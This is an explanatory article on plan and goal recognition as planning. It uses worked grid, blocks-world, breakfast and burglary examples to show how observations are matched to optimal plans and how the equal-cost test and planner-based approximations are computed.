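# Plan Recognition from Partial Observations: Matching Observed Actions to the Optimal Plans an Agent Could Be Pursuing

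## What is plan recognition, and what does the observer know?

Plan recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve, and how, from some of its actions. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. AI researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) mentions as typical uses a user interface that suggests the next command and an intrusion detection system that has to act before the attacker has finished.

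Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) use the example of Alice making breakfast in their conference tutorial, *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*. She will drink either coffee, which requires a mug and ground beans, or juice, which requires a glass and pressed oranges. She will eat either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. Suppose someone in the next room hears the coffee grinder and then the fridge door. The grinder suggests that she is making coffee, but the fridge door gives little indication of what she will eat, because the cream cheese and the milk are both in the fridge. The listener has also missed anything Alice did quietly, such as taking down a mug. The listener is called the observer, and a program that does the same job is called a recogniser.

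### The vocabulary of planning

Most of the vocabulary comes from automated planning, because *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), the founding paper of this approach, treated recognition as planning in reverse. A recogniser starts from actions and looks for the goal, whereas a planner looks for actions that achieve a given goal.

Their notation is STRIPS, which dates from 1971. A *fluent* is a statement that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "the mug is on the table". A *state* is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment. An *action* has preconditions, which are the fluents that must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which consist of a list of fluents it makes true and a list of fluents it makes false. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), write the change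 as a small piece of set arithmetic. The agent can perform action a in state s if Pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is then

s′ = (s ∪ Add(a)) ∖ Del(a).

The drinks half of Alice's breakfast might look like this, if she starts with the mug and the glass in the cupboard and the beans and oranges whole:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-mug | mug in cupboard | mug on table | mug in cupboard |
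| grind-beans | beans whole | beans ground | beans whole |
| brew | beans ground, mug on table | coffee in mug | beans ground |
| take-glass | glass in cupboard | glass on table | glass in cupboard |
| press-oranges | oranges whole | juice in jug | oranges whole |
| pour-juice | juice in jug, glass on table | juice in glass | juice in jug |

A *goal* is a set of fluents that the agent wants to be true, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. Every action has a cost of zero or more, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. An *optimal plan* for a goal is one with the lowest cost. If every action costs 1, the optimal plans are the shortest ones. A goal may have many optimal plans. Coffee has two, each of cost 3, because Alice can take the mug and grind the beans in either order.

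The observer knows all this and also has a list of *candidate goals* to choose from. The observer sees a *partial observation sequence*, which contains some of the agent's actions in the order they happened, with gaps allowed anywhere. In many versions of the problem, the observer also starts with a *prior probability* for each candidate goal, which is how likely the goal was before the observer saw any actions. If Alice has coffee six days out of seven, the prior for coffee is 6/7.

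The restriction to optimal plans lets the observer treat Alice's actions as evidence of her goal. Alice could grind the beans, leave them, and make juice, but that plan has a cost of 4 when juice can be made at a cost of 3. If the observer gave such plans as much weight as optimal ones, seeing her grind the beans would not be evidence for any particular goal. Ramírez and Geffner justify the restriction by saying that the optimal plans are what a perfectly rational agent might do.

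### Recognising the goal and recognising the plan

Goal recognition identifies only the agent's goal, while plan recognition also identifies the plan. In the kitchen, anyone who hears the grinder can conclude that Alice wants coffee, since no optimal plan for juice includes grinding beans. But both optimal plans for coffee include it, so a helper can't tell from the sound whether the mug is already on the table or still has to be fetched.

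Many papers say "plan recognition" when they mean goal recognition alone, including the founding paper by Ramírez and Geffner. Mirsky and colleagues note on their slide about it that the initial work "was actually doing goal recognition". The paper defines the solution as the *optimal goal set*, which contains every candidate goal that has at least one optimal plan compatible with the observed actions. Plans are used to test each goal, but the solution contains only goals, so it is the same whether a goal has one such plan or five. The solution also doesn't rank the goals, which Ramírez and Geffner call a critical limitation.

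In *What's the Context?* (2021), a survey of the assumptions behind this kind of work, Masters and Vered say they think the loose use of "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" matters. An observer who has identified the plan has arguably identified the goal too, but can identify the goal without knowing the plan, as Masters and Sardina showed in 2017 for agents that travel along paths. Masters and Vered would therefore let authors use the terms interchangeably only if their method demonstrably recognizes both plans and goals. Some methods aim to do both, including the one Sohrabi and colleagues published in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (2016).

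Activity recognition turns raw sensor data into labelled actions, for instance a noise into "grind-beans", and work on recognising goals and plans generally assumes that this step is already done. "Intent recognition" is a vaguer term. Mirsky and colleagues advise against using it, since people apply it to anything from a commitment to carry out a plan to what a senior officer wanted to happen. Research on multi-agent systems, however, defines "intention" as a goal an agent has committed to, together with the plan it has adopted to achieve it.

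### From plan libraries to domain models

Early recognisers compared the observed actions with a *plan library*, without doing any planning. A plan library is a hand-written description of the ways agents achieve goals in a domain. It is typically a hierarchy in which goals break down into sub-plans, and these break down further into observable actions. It may also contain rules about the order of the steps.

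Kautz and Allen (1986), in *Generalized Plan Recognition*, used cooking as an example. In their plan library, making a pasta dish consists of making noodles, boiling them and making a sauce, and fettuccine marinara is the special case that uses fettuccine and marinara sauce. Their method looks for the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for all the observations. This biases it towards agents with few goals, and it provides no way to compare how likely different explanations are. Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, gave rules for building a Bayesian network, a graph that links statements by conditional probabilities, and used it to find the most probable plans. In their better-known 1993 paper, as Albrecht and Stone describe it, each network has a high-level plan at its root, and someone must supply that plan's prior probability.

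Writing the library is the hard part. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, grants that recognition with a library is computationally efficient, but the library's author must specify every possible plan for every agent beforehand. If Alice crushes her beans in a mortar and no plan in the library includes that action, the recogniser cannot explain it. According to Ramírez and Geffner, libraries also have trouble with joint plans, in which the agent works towards several goals together.

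In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the plan library with a model of the domain. The observer still asks which goals have a plan compatible with the observations, but the plan must now be optimal rather than in the library. The input consists of the fluents, the initial state, the actions with their preconditions, effects and costs, the candidate goals and the observations. A planning algorithm generates plans when the recogniser needs them, so nobody has to list them in advance.

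They were not quite the first or only researchers to do without a library. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) credits Hong with recognition from a domain model in 2000 and 2001, and Masters and Vered say that Baker and colleagues and Pattison and Long developed the idea independently of them at about the same time. But the 2009 formulation is the one that others built on, and recent work such as *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses it.

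Replacing the library with a model loses the library's ability to record habits. If Alice always takes the mug before she grinds, a library can contain only that order, whereas the model in the table above gives no reason to prefer it. A library can also contain wasteful plans that people really follow, while the 2009 method misses an agent who follows one. The method also cannot recognize goals outside its list of candidates, though a library has the same limitation with goals its author left out.

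Anyone who already has a good plan library can keep using it. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) translates a library into a STRIPS problem whose plans are exactly the library's plans. All actions in the translated problem have zero cost, so no plan is excluded because of its cost. The translation does not work in the other direction, which is one reason Ramírez and Geffner regard domain models as more general than libraries.

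Someone, usually an expert, still has to write the domain model. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where no model is available. The recogniser must then learn from recorded behaviour or from a simulator, and often needs a lot of data.

### Two terms with two meanings each

"Partial observation" can mean that some actions are missing from the record, as when the observer leaves the kitchen for five minutes, or that the observer sees each state incompletely, as when watching through a half-open door that hides the worktop. Masters and Vered propose keeping "observability" for how much each observation conveys and calling the gaps "missing" observations. Most authors in the field still use "partial observation" to mean the gaps. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines partial observability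 as an ordered subset of the agent's actions, and contrasts this with the usage in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model of agents who cannot see the whole state themselves.

In the classical setting, actions have deterministic effects and the observer knows the initial state, so a complete record of the actions is enough to work out every state along the way. The observer is uncertain about the states only when actions are missing from the record.

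An agent can lack information about the world while the observer lacks information about the agent. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) gives an example in which a man searches three drawers for item A, item B or both. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and drawer 2 with probability 0.4. B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. One time in five, he overlooks an item that is in front of him. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, and may have missed other actions in between. The prior probabilities that he is looking for A, B or both are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The three observations change them to 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. Drawer 1 is an odd place to start looking for B, and returning to it makes sense if he thinks he may have overlooked A.

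"Noise" is the other troublesome word. It can mean a false observation, of something that never happened, or suboptimal behaviour, which did happen but was not the most efficient way to reach the goal. If the grinder was really the neighbour's, the recogniser should consider plans for Alice that contain no grinding. If instead she took out a glass, then changed her mind and fetched a mug for her coffee, the glass belongs in the account of what she did, and the recogniser has to allow for a suboptimal plan. A method built for one of these cases may fail in the other, and Masters and Vered worry that the shared word leads researchers to think they have covered both. They would reserve "noise" for false observations.

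Ramírez and Geffner used it in the other sense in 2010, when they pointed out a weakness of their own 2009 method. In their example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six possible destinations but does not take a shortest path. No optimal plan for any of the six destinations fits its actions, so the method rules out all of them, including the one the agent reaches.

### What the observer takes for granted

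An observer also needs a view of the agent's attitude to being watched. In *keyhole* recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or does not care. In *intended* recognition, the agent knows about the observer and tries to make its purpose clear, as Alice would if she held up the mug. In *deceptive* recognition, which other authors call adversarial or obstructed, the agent tries to hide its purpose or suggest a false one. For example, Alice might run the grinder to hide that she is making juice.

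These labels describe what the observer believes about the agent, and the observer can be wrong. Masters and Vered call an observer naïve if it always assumes keyhole recognition, and researchers in deceptive planning commonly assume that the observers being deceived are naïve. People who build recognisers usually assume keyhole recognition too, which lets them treat each action as a step towards the goal without asking whether the agent chose it to influence what the observer believes.

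Masters and Vered reviewed the model-based literature and found 20 assumptions, many of them unstated. The table lists the main defaults, which a reader can presume when a paper does not specify otherwise.

| Subject | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| States | discrete | continuous |
| Environment | changes only when the agent acts | changes independently |
| Effects of actions | certain | probabilistic |
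| Domain model | known | partly known, unknown |
| Agents | one | several |
| Goal | one, unchanging | several, ordered sub-goals, changing |
| Priors | equal | unequal |
| Processing | after all observations are in | as each observation arrives |
| Record of actions | has gaps | complete |
| Accuracy | every observation is true | some are false |
| What the observer sees | actions | fluents, whole states |
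| Agent's attitude | keyhole | intended, deceptive |
| Agent's rationality | sensitive to cost | fully optimal, deliberately suboptimal |
| Agent's model of the world | same as the observer's | different |
| Observer | competent | fallible |

The 2009 paper makes nearly all of these assumptions. Its rationality assumption is stricter than the default because it allows only fully optimal agents, and it does not use priors because it does not compute probabilities.

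The shared model is perhaps the easiest assumption to overlook. It lets the observer ask, "What would I be after if I were doing that?" The model covers costs as well as facts. If Alice walks the long way round the table because the floor on the other side is wet, an observer who doesn't know about the wet floor will think her route is wasteful, even though it is optimal by her own costs.

The simplifying assumption that an agent has a single, unchanging goal has persisted. Baker and colleagues explored agents that change their goals as early as 2005, but Masters and Vered found in 2021 that the idea had not become common, and Mirsky and colleagues still list agents with more than one goal among the open challenges in 2026. Amado and colleagues note that most methods also assume the true goal is among the candidates.

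Counting only one agent leaves out the observer, who is often in the same room. This is fine as long as the observer only watches. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), however, the observer can act in the agent's environment to find out the goal sooner.

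## When does an optimal plan match a partial sequence of observed actions?

Ramírez and Geffner define a plan recognition problem as a triple T = ⟨P, 𝒢, O⟩, where P is the planning domain (including the initial state), 𝒢 is the set of candidate goals, and O = o₁, …, oₘ is the observation sequence. P does not include a goal, so adding each candidate goal G to P gives the observer one ordinary planning problem per candidate.

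### Matching a single plan

A plan matches an observation sequence if it contains the observed actions in the same order, with any number of other actions before, between and after them. Most papers write that the plan "satisfies" or "embeds" the observations. Formally, if π[i] is the i-th action of a plan π, then π matches O when there is a strictly increasing function f from positions in O to positions in π such that

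π[f(j)] = oⱼ for every j from 1 to m.

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with the plan a, b, c, d, e, a. It matches the observations b, d, a, with f(1) = 2, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 6. It also matches a, c, a, using positions 1, 3 and 6. It does not match b, d, c, because the plan's only c comes before its d. More than one function may be suitable. If the observer saw a single a, it could be the plan's first action or its last, and the plan matches either way.

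The function must be strictly increasing so that each observation maps to a different action in the plan. Otherwise, a plan that contains b once would match a record that contains b twice.

This test is looser than some alternatives. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026), which uses goal recognition to guide a planner's search, adopts the same definition but distinguishes it from two stricter relations. A plan *extends* a sequence if it begins with exactly those actions, which is the right test for an observer who has missed nothing since the start. A plan *contains* a sequence if the actions occur in it as an unbroken block, which suits an observer who arrived late but missed nothing after that. Embedding allows gaps anywhere, so the observed actions need not be possible one straight after the other, since the agent may have done whatever was necessary in between.

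### Which goals stay in

The optimal goal set follows directly from the definition of a match:

𝒢* = { G ∈ 𝒢 : some optimal plan for G matches O }.

A goal stays in the set if at least one of its optimal plans matches the observations, even if its other optimal plans don't. So if the agent is following an optimal plan for one of the candidate goals, and every observation is true, the agent's goal must be in the set, because the plan it is following matches. If the definition required every optimal plan to match, the agent's goal could be excluded just because the agent chose one optimal plan over another.

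In the example from the 2009 paper, an agent starts in Room A of a building with rooms lettered A to K and is heading for Room C, Room I or Room K. The observer sees it move from Room A to Room B and, later, from Room F to Room G. The optimal goal set contains Rooms I and K, because each has a shortest route that includes both moves in that order. Room C has no such route, so the observer can rule it out despite missing everything between Room B and Room F.

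Further observations can remove goals from the set but never add any, because a plan that matches a record of observations also matches that record with some entries deleted. With no observations, the set contains every goal the agent can reach.

### Four goals on a grid

On a grid with three columns and three rows, the plans are few enough to count. Cell (x, y) is in column x and row y, both numbered from 0. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, (0,0), and can move up, down, left or right, with each move having a cost of 1. The four candidate goals are A at (2,2), B at (0,2), C at (1,2) and D at (2,0).

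An action is a move between two particular cells, so going up from (0,0) and going up from (0,1) are different actions. Suppose the observer sees the move (0,0)→(0,1) and later the move (1,2)→(2,2).

| Goal | Least cost | Optimal plans | Matching after the first observation | Matching after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2,2) | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| B = (0,2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C = (1,2) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
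| D = (2,0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first observation rules out D, whose only optimal plan is to move right twice. A remains a candidate even though half of its optimal plans begin with a move to the right. If every optimal plan had to match, only B would remain, and the recognizer would already have ruled out A and C even if the agent were heading to one of them.

The later move rules out B and C, because no shortest route to either of them enters (2,2). Two plans for A still match, up-up-right-right and up-right-up-right. The observer now knows the goal but not the plan, since the agent could have gone through the corner at (0,2) or the centre at (1,1).

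A single plan has to account for all the observations. Suppose the observer had instead seen (0,0)→(1,0) and then (0,1)→(0,2). Each of these moves belongs to some optimal plan for A, but no optimal plan includes both, because the agent would have to move back to the left between them. The same is true for the other three goals, so the set is empty. An empty set means that some assumption is wrong. The agent may not be behaving optimally, an observation may be false, or the true goal may not be on the list.

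Even a complete record may leave several goals in the set. If the agent goes up twice, it has completed B's only optimal plan, but it has also started a shortest route to A and one to C. Nothing in the definition indicates whether the agent has finished. This may be why some ambiguity remained in Ramírez and Geffner's own tests when they supplied every action of the plan. In one domain, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of about twenty words, and a tower that spells one word can be a stage in building another. The optimal goal set still contained 1.24 words on average.

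An observer can easily check whether one plan matches by going through it from left to right, finding the first occurrence of the first observed action, then looking for each subsequent one in the rest of the plan. The difficulty is that there can be many optimal plans. A grid of ten by ten cells has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, so practical methods test for a match without listing them.

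### Observing facts

An observer often sees an action's effect but not the action itself, such as the mug on the table but not Alice taking it down. Ramírez and Geffner handle an observed fact p by adding a dummy action, NOOP(p), whose precondition and effect are both p, and treating the fact as an observation of that action. A plan can include NOOP(p) only at a point where p is true, so the definition of a match doesn't need to change.

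The dummy action must have zero cost, as it does in Nelson (2020), *Partial-Order Ambiguous Observations of Fluents and Actions for Goal Recognition as Planning*. If its cost were positive, removing it would always give a lower-cost plan for the same goal, so no optimal plan would include it.

On the grid, suppose the observer knows only that the agent was at (1,1) at some point. Four of A's six optimal plans and two of C's three pass through that cell, so A and C stay in the set and B and D drop out.

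Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, argue that facts are the more general kind of observation, because sensors often detect the effects of actions and not the actions themselves. They match the observed facts to the states a plan passes through, using a function f that only has to be non-decreasing, since several observed facts can hold in the same state. They can still handle an observed action by giving it its own fluent, which no other action makes true. A plan may also leave some observations unexplained, at a penalty, in case they are false.

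An observed fact may have been true long before anyone observed it. Nelson and Cardona-Rivera (2020), in *Partial-Order, Partially-Seen Observations of Fluents or Actions for Plan Recognition as Planning*, require only that the fact is true at some point in the relevant stretch of the plan, whether or not an action in that stretch made it true. If someone hears Alice's grinder, then looks in and sees the mug still in the cupboard, Alice's plan must be to grind the beans, take the mug and brew. The mug has been in the cupboard all along, but seeing it there after the grinding rules out the plan in which she takes it first.

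### When silence is evidence

Because the basic definition allows gaps anywhere, the observer learns nothing from failing to see an action. This sometimes discards information. For example, if the grinder is loud enough to hear from anywhere in the house, not hearing it all morning is evidence that the agent isn't making coffee.

Ramírez and Geffner propose deleting an action from the domain if the observer would certainly have noticed it and it is not among the observations. If grind-beans is deleted, for example, Alice has no plan for coffee, so coffee is ruled out as her goal.

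Deleting an action because no sensor recorded it works best once the agent has finished. If Alice is still in the kitchen, she may grind the beans a minute from now, and deleting the action excludes that too. Deletion can also change which plans are optimal. Suppose a sensor on the grid covers the move (0,1)→(0,2) and has recorded nothing. With that move deleted, the optimal plan for B costs 4 instead of 2, and B can stay in the set because of a detour that a rational agent had no reason to make. The observer can avoid this by still requiring a plan for B to cost 2, the original minimum.

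A more careful approach is to model the sensors. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) use a sensor model that maps each path to the observation sequences it could produce, where a path is the part of a plan that the agent has carried out so far. In one of their examples, passengers cross an airport terminal where only some parts of the floor have sensors, so steps elsewhere leave no trace. A path then matches a record only if its observable steps are exactly the ones in the record. Because the model applies only to the path so far, the plan can still include later actions that the observer hasn't seen yet.

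On the grid, this kind of information can identify the plan as well as the goal. Given the observed moves (0,0)→(0,1) and (1,2)→(2,2), the two remaining plans differ only in whether the agent went through (0,2) or (1,1). If a reliable sensor at (1,1) recorded nothing, the agent must have gone up-up-right-right.

### When the order is uncertain

Ramírez and Geffner remark that the observations need not form a single sequence and that a partial order would do, but they do not work out the details. Nelson and Cardona-Rivera do, and they add observations that the observer only half saw. They build a record out of three kinds of group:

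- An *ordered group* matches a stretch of the plan if the stretch can be cut into consecutive pieces, each of which matches one member of the group, in order.
- An *unordered group* matches a stretch if every member does, in whatever order.
- An *option group* lists the possible readings of one ambiguous observation and matches if at least one of them does.

Ordered and unordered groups can contain other groups, so the definition refers to stretches of a plan rather than single positions. If every observation is a clearly seen action and the whole record is one ordered group, the definition gives the same result as the 2009 definition.

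Their example is a museum burglary. Cameras show the culprit entering the office, pocketing something from a drawer, either cash or the key to a chest, and running into a back room without cameras. An investigator later finds the back room's window open, the chest unlocked and empty, and the culprit gone. Nelson writes the record as an ordered group with four members: entering the building, an option group (taking the key or taking the money), entering the back room, and an unordered group (the open window, the empty chest and the culprit's exit).

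The possible motives are stealing the cash, stealing the contents of the chest and destroying those contents. The theft from the drawer fits all three. But a thief who only wants cash has no reason to open the chest, and one who wants the contents has no reason to open the window. Only a culprit who wants to destroy the contents by throwing them out of the window has an optimal plan that matches the whole record. A recogniser that needs a single sequence would have to leave out the evidence from the back room or guess its order. If it guessed that the exit came before the opening of the window, it could rule out the true motive.

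Nelson and Cardona-Rivera tested the method on the planning problems from the 2009 paper. They took an optimal plan for the true goal, removed half of it at random and obscured part of the rest. Up to half of the observations lost their exact order, and up to a quarter of the observed actions lost one detail, such as which block the agent had moved. They also ran the 2009 method on the same records after removing whatever it could not express. In cases where the 2009 method left more than one goal in the set, it left an average of 3.91, and the new method left 2.51.

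Most of the benefit came from the word-building domain. In the other three, the 2009 method usually found the right goal even from the reduced record. The new method was also slower. For word-building problems with both kinds of obscured action, it reduced the average set from 5.01 goals to 3.42 but took 116 seconds instead of 41.

### Why only optimal plans count

Without some restriction on plans, the test would not exclude any goal on the grid. The agent can always make each observed move in order, walking to the cell where it begins, and then go to any goal. For instance, up-down-right-right contains the first observed move and reaches D. The same problem arises in any domain where the agent can get from any state to any other.

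Ramírez and Geffner therefore restrict the plans by cost. They think the costs implicitly indicate which actions a rational agent is likely to take.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a plan counts if it results from breaking a task into subtasks by methods given in advance, even if the plan isn't optimal. The definition of a match is the same. In the paper's example of how this test can fail, an agent making soup picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate and goes back to cooking. If no method for making soup includes picking up a plate, the recogniser rejects soup outright, although everything else the agent did points to it. One unnecessary step has the same effect when plans must be optimal.

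The restriction also makes the result sensitive to small differences in cost. If every move on the grid costs 1 and the observer sees only (0,1)→(0,2), then A, B and C are all in the optimal goal set. If that move costs 1.1, the only plan for A that includes it costs 4.1, while the other five still cost 4, so A drops out. C drops out for the same reason. B stays because the alternatives to going straight up cost much more. Changing the cost of one move by 0.1 thus removes two of the three goals, and few people who write domain models could justify their costs to that precision.

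The optimal goal set is unranked, so A, B and C count equally after the agent's first move up on the grid, even though an agent heading for B had to start by moving up and one heading for A could just as well have moved right. In the word-building tests, when the observer saw about one action of an eight- or nine-action plan, the set still contained ten of the twenty words on average. An observer who wants to hand the agent its next block needs to know which of those ten words is most likely, and Ramírez and Geffner later used probabilities based on differences in plan cost to determine this.

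## How can the match be tested without listing every optimal plan?

Listing every optimal plan for each candidate goal and checking for a match is practical only for small problems. On a 20-by-20 grid of cells, an agent has about 35 billion shortest routes between opposite corners, although each route takes only 38 moves. The number of plans also grows quickly when steps can come in any order. If Alice's breakfast took ten independent steps, she could order them in 3,628,800 ways.

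Standard test problems for planners are no easier. In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) tried to count the plans for 1,094 of them, at first including only plans no longer than the shortest one known. With 30 minutes per problem, the most successful program finished 351. Of the problems fully counted, the median had more than 100 plans and the largest had more than 10¹⁵.

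Listing every optimal plan is sometimes impossible. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) points out that a goal can have infinitely many optimal plans if some actions form a zero-cost loop. The dummy action NOOP(p), which stands for an observed fact, is such a loop, because the agent can repeat it any number of times without increasing the plan's cost.

To decide whether a goal belongs in the set, the observer only needs to know whether at least one optimal plan matches. Ramírez and Geffner showed in 2009 that comparing two plan costs is enough to determine whether such a plan exists.

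### Turning observations into goals

An ordinary planner takes a domain and a goal, and has no input for observations. Ramírez and Geffner therefore rewrite the problem so that matching the observations becomes part of the goal. For the i-th observation, they add two things to the domain:

- A *marker*, which is a new fluent, seen-i. It is false at the start, and no action makes it false again once it is true.
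- A *copy* of the observed action, with the same cost, preconditions and effects. The copy also makes seen-i true. Unless i = 1, it also requires seen-(i−1) to be true already.

They then add all the markers to each candidate goal G, which gives the extended goal

G′ = G ∪ {seen-1, …, seen-m}.

Take the three-by-three grid again, with the observed moves (0,0)→(0,1) and (1,2)→(2,2). The domain keeps its original actions and gains two copies:

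| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0)→(0,1), original | at (0,0) | at (0,1) | at (0,0) |
| (0,0)→(0,1), copy | at (0,0) | at (0,1), seen-1 | at (0,0) |
| (1,2)→(2,2), original | at (1,2) | at (2,2) | at (1,2) |
| (1,2)→(2,2), copy | at (1,2), seen-1 | at (2,2), seen-2 | at (1,2) |

The agent cannot use the second copy until it has used the first, so it can make both markers true only by performing the observed moves in the observed order. It can do anything else before, between and after them.

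The original actions have to stay because an agent may also perform an observed action at some other time. Suppose the agent did a, b, a, but the observer saw only b and then a. The first a cannot be the copy because the marker for b is not yet true, so the plan uses the original there and the copy at the end. If the observer saw the same action twice, each sighting gets its own copy and its own marker.

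Every plan for G′ in the new domain therefore corresponds to a plan for G in the old domain that matches the observations, and vice versa. Swapping copies and originals turns one plan into the other without changing its cost. The new problem is only slightly larger, with one extra fluent and one extra action per observation.

### The equal-cost test

Let c(G) be the least cost of reaching G, and c(G′) the least cost of reaching G with all the markers true. A plan for G′ is always a plan for G as well, so c(G′) can never be lower than c(G). Ramírez and Geffner prove that, for any goal the agent can reach,

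G ∈ 𝒢* exactly when c(G′) = c(G).

If some optimal plan for G matches the observations, replacing its matched actions with their copies gives a plan for G′ of the same cost, so c(G′) = c(G). Conversely, if the two costs are equal, replacing the copies in an optimal plan for G′ with the original actions gives a plan for G that contains the observed actions in order. This plan has cost c(G), so it is optimal, and G belongs in the set.

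On the grid, the costs are as follows:

| Goal | c(G) | c(G′) after the first observation | c(G′) after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2,2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B = (0,2) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C = (1,2) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D = (2,0) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The first observation rules out D and the second rules out B and C, which agrees with counting the plans by hand. To reach B after both observed moves, the agent has to go to (2,2), which takes four moves, and then return along the top row. Two of A's optimal plans match, but the test would give the same answer if only one did.

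In Ramírez and Geffner's worked example, six lettered blocks form a single tower that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The agent wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, later lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. The paper reports that c(G) is 14 for all three words and that only "tray" still has a cost of 14 when the observations are added.

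For "tray", the correct figure appears to be 16. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. The agent has to move S and E out of the way once each. It has to move A, R and T twice each, because all three start above Y, which must be clear before the agent can build on it. That makes eight moves, or 16 actions.

The conclusion still holds, because those eight moves can include all three observed actions. T stays on the table until the end, when the agent picks it up and puts it on top. For "year", the agent only has to move T out of the way. It can finish the word and then pick T up again, but this extra action raises the cost from 14 to 15. For "yeast", T belongs at the bottom, so the agent can't start building on it until after the late pick-up, which raises the cost from 14 to 18.

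### A simpler encoding

In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the copies with *conditional effects*, which occur only if a certain fluent is true when the agent performs the action. The first observed action makes seen-1 true in addition to its normal effects. Each later observed action makes its own marker true if the previous marker is already true. On the grid, the move (1,2)→(2,2) makes seen-2 true if seen-1 is true, and otherwise just moves the agent. The last marker can become true only after all the others, so only it has to be added to the goal.

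A planner can also use this encoding to find the lowest-cost plan that does not match, by requiring the last marker to be false when the plan ends. The 2009 encoding doesn't allow this, because the agent could perform the original version of an observed action instead of its copy, which would leave the marker false even though the plan matched.

For goal B and the first observation alone, the lowest-cost matching plan is up-up, with a cost of 2. The lowest-cost plan that doesn't match is right-up-left-up, with a cost of 4. Ramírez and Geffner use this second cost to calculate each goal's probability.

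For planners that do not support conditional effects, one can split each observed action into two versions, the first requiring the previous marker to be true and the second requiring it to be false.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses conditional effects in the same way to model a person watching a robot. It divides c(G) by c(G′), so a goal in the optimal goal set scores 1 and any other goal scores less. After both observations on the grid, A would score 1, C 0.6, and B and D 0.33 each.

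### Computing the costs exactly

Ramírez and Geffner ran the exact test in 2009 with HSP*, a planner that finds optimal plans by A* search. A* repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the remaining cost is never overestimated, the first complete plan that A* selects is optimal.

The planner first finds c(G), then uses it as an upper limit when it searches for a plan for G′. It can drop any partial plan whose estimated total cost exceeds the limit, since that plan cannot lead to one with cost c(G). On the grid, the limit for D is 2. After the observed move up, the agent has made one move and is still three moves from D, for a total of 4, so the planner drops that branch.

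They made three further savings:

- They compute c(G) in the original domain, because the copies cannot make G any cheaper to reach.
- They skip plans that use the same copy twice, because its marker is already true after the first use.
- They replace the second A* search with one round of IDA*, a depth-first search that goes down each branch until the estimated total passes a fixed limit. Here one round is enough. No plan for G′ can cost less than c(G), and a plan that costs more is of no interest.

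### Two approximations

Planners that accept any reasonably good plan are much faster than optimal planners, but the equal-cost test does not work with them. If such a planner finds a plan of cost 4 for G and a plan of cost 6 for G′, the observer doesn't know whether either plan is optimal, so the comparison doesn't show whether the optimal costs are equal. Ramírez and Geffner's two approximations therefore count how many of the observed actions a good plan for G can include, and keep the goals with the highest count.

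The first approximation modifies FF, a fast planner that Hoffmann and Nebel describe in *The FF Planning System* (2011). FF estimates the distance to a goal with a *relaxed plan*, which solves an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. On a relaxed grid, an agent that moves to a new cell also stays in the old one, so it never has to go back. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that finding a relaxed plan takes polynomial time, although finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

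FF searches the states near its current one until it finds a state with a shorter relaxed plan, moves there and repeats. It considers only the actions the relaxed plan suggests as useful next steps. This can lead it into a dead end. If it does, FF starts again with a slower search that does not skip anything, as *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains.

Ramírez and Geffner make FF favour the copies of observed actions at two points. When several ways of achieving a fact in a relaxed plan are equally good, FF takes the one that includes the most copies. When it finds a better state during search, it examines all the states at the same distance and moves to the improved state whose relaxed plan includes the most copies, instead of stopping at the first. FF produces one plan for each goal, and the recogniser counts the copies in that plan.

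They also let the planner skip an observation. Under the strict encoding, a plan that misses the first observation cannot get credit for any later one, so a goal that explains everything except the first observation would score no better than a goal that explains nothing.

The second approximation uses no search. The recogniser builds a single relaxed plan for each goal from the initial state, with the same preference for copies, and counts the copies in it. On the grid, after both observations, the relaxed plan for A includes two copies, the plans for B and C include one each, and the plan for D includes none, so the method correctly keeps only A.

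In the six-block example, the two approximations give different answers. The modified FF finds a plan for "tray" that includes all three observed actions, but its plans for the other words include two, so it keeps only "tray". The relaxed plans exclude none of the words. The results differ because one of the observed actions is the agent picking T up from the table. In the relaxed problem, the agent never lets go of T after lifting it off A, so it has no reason to pick it up again.

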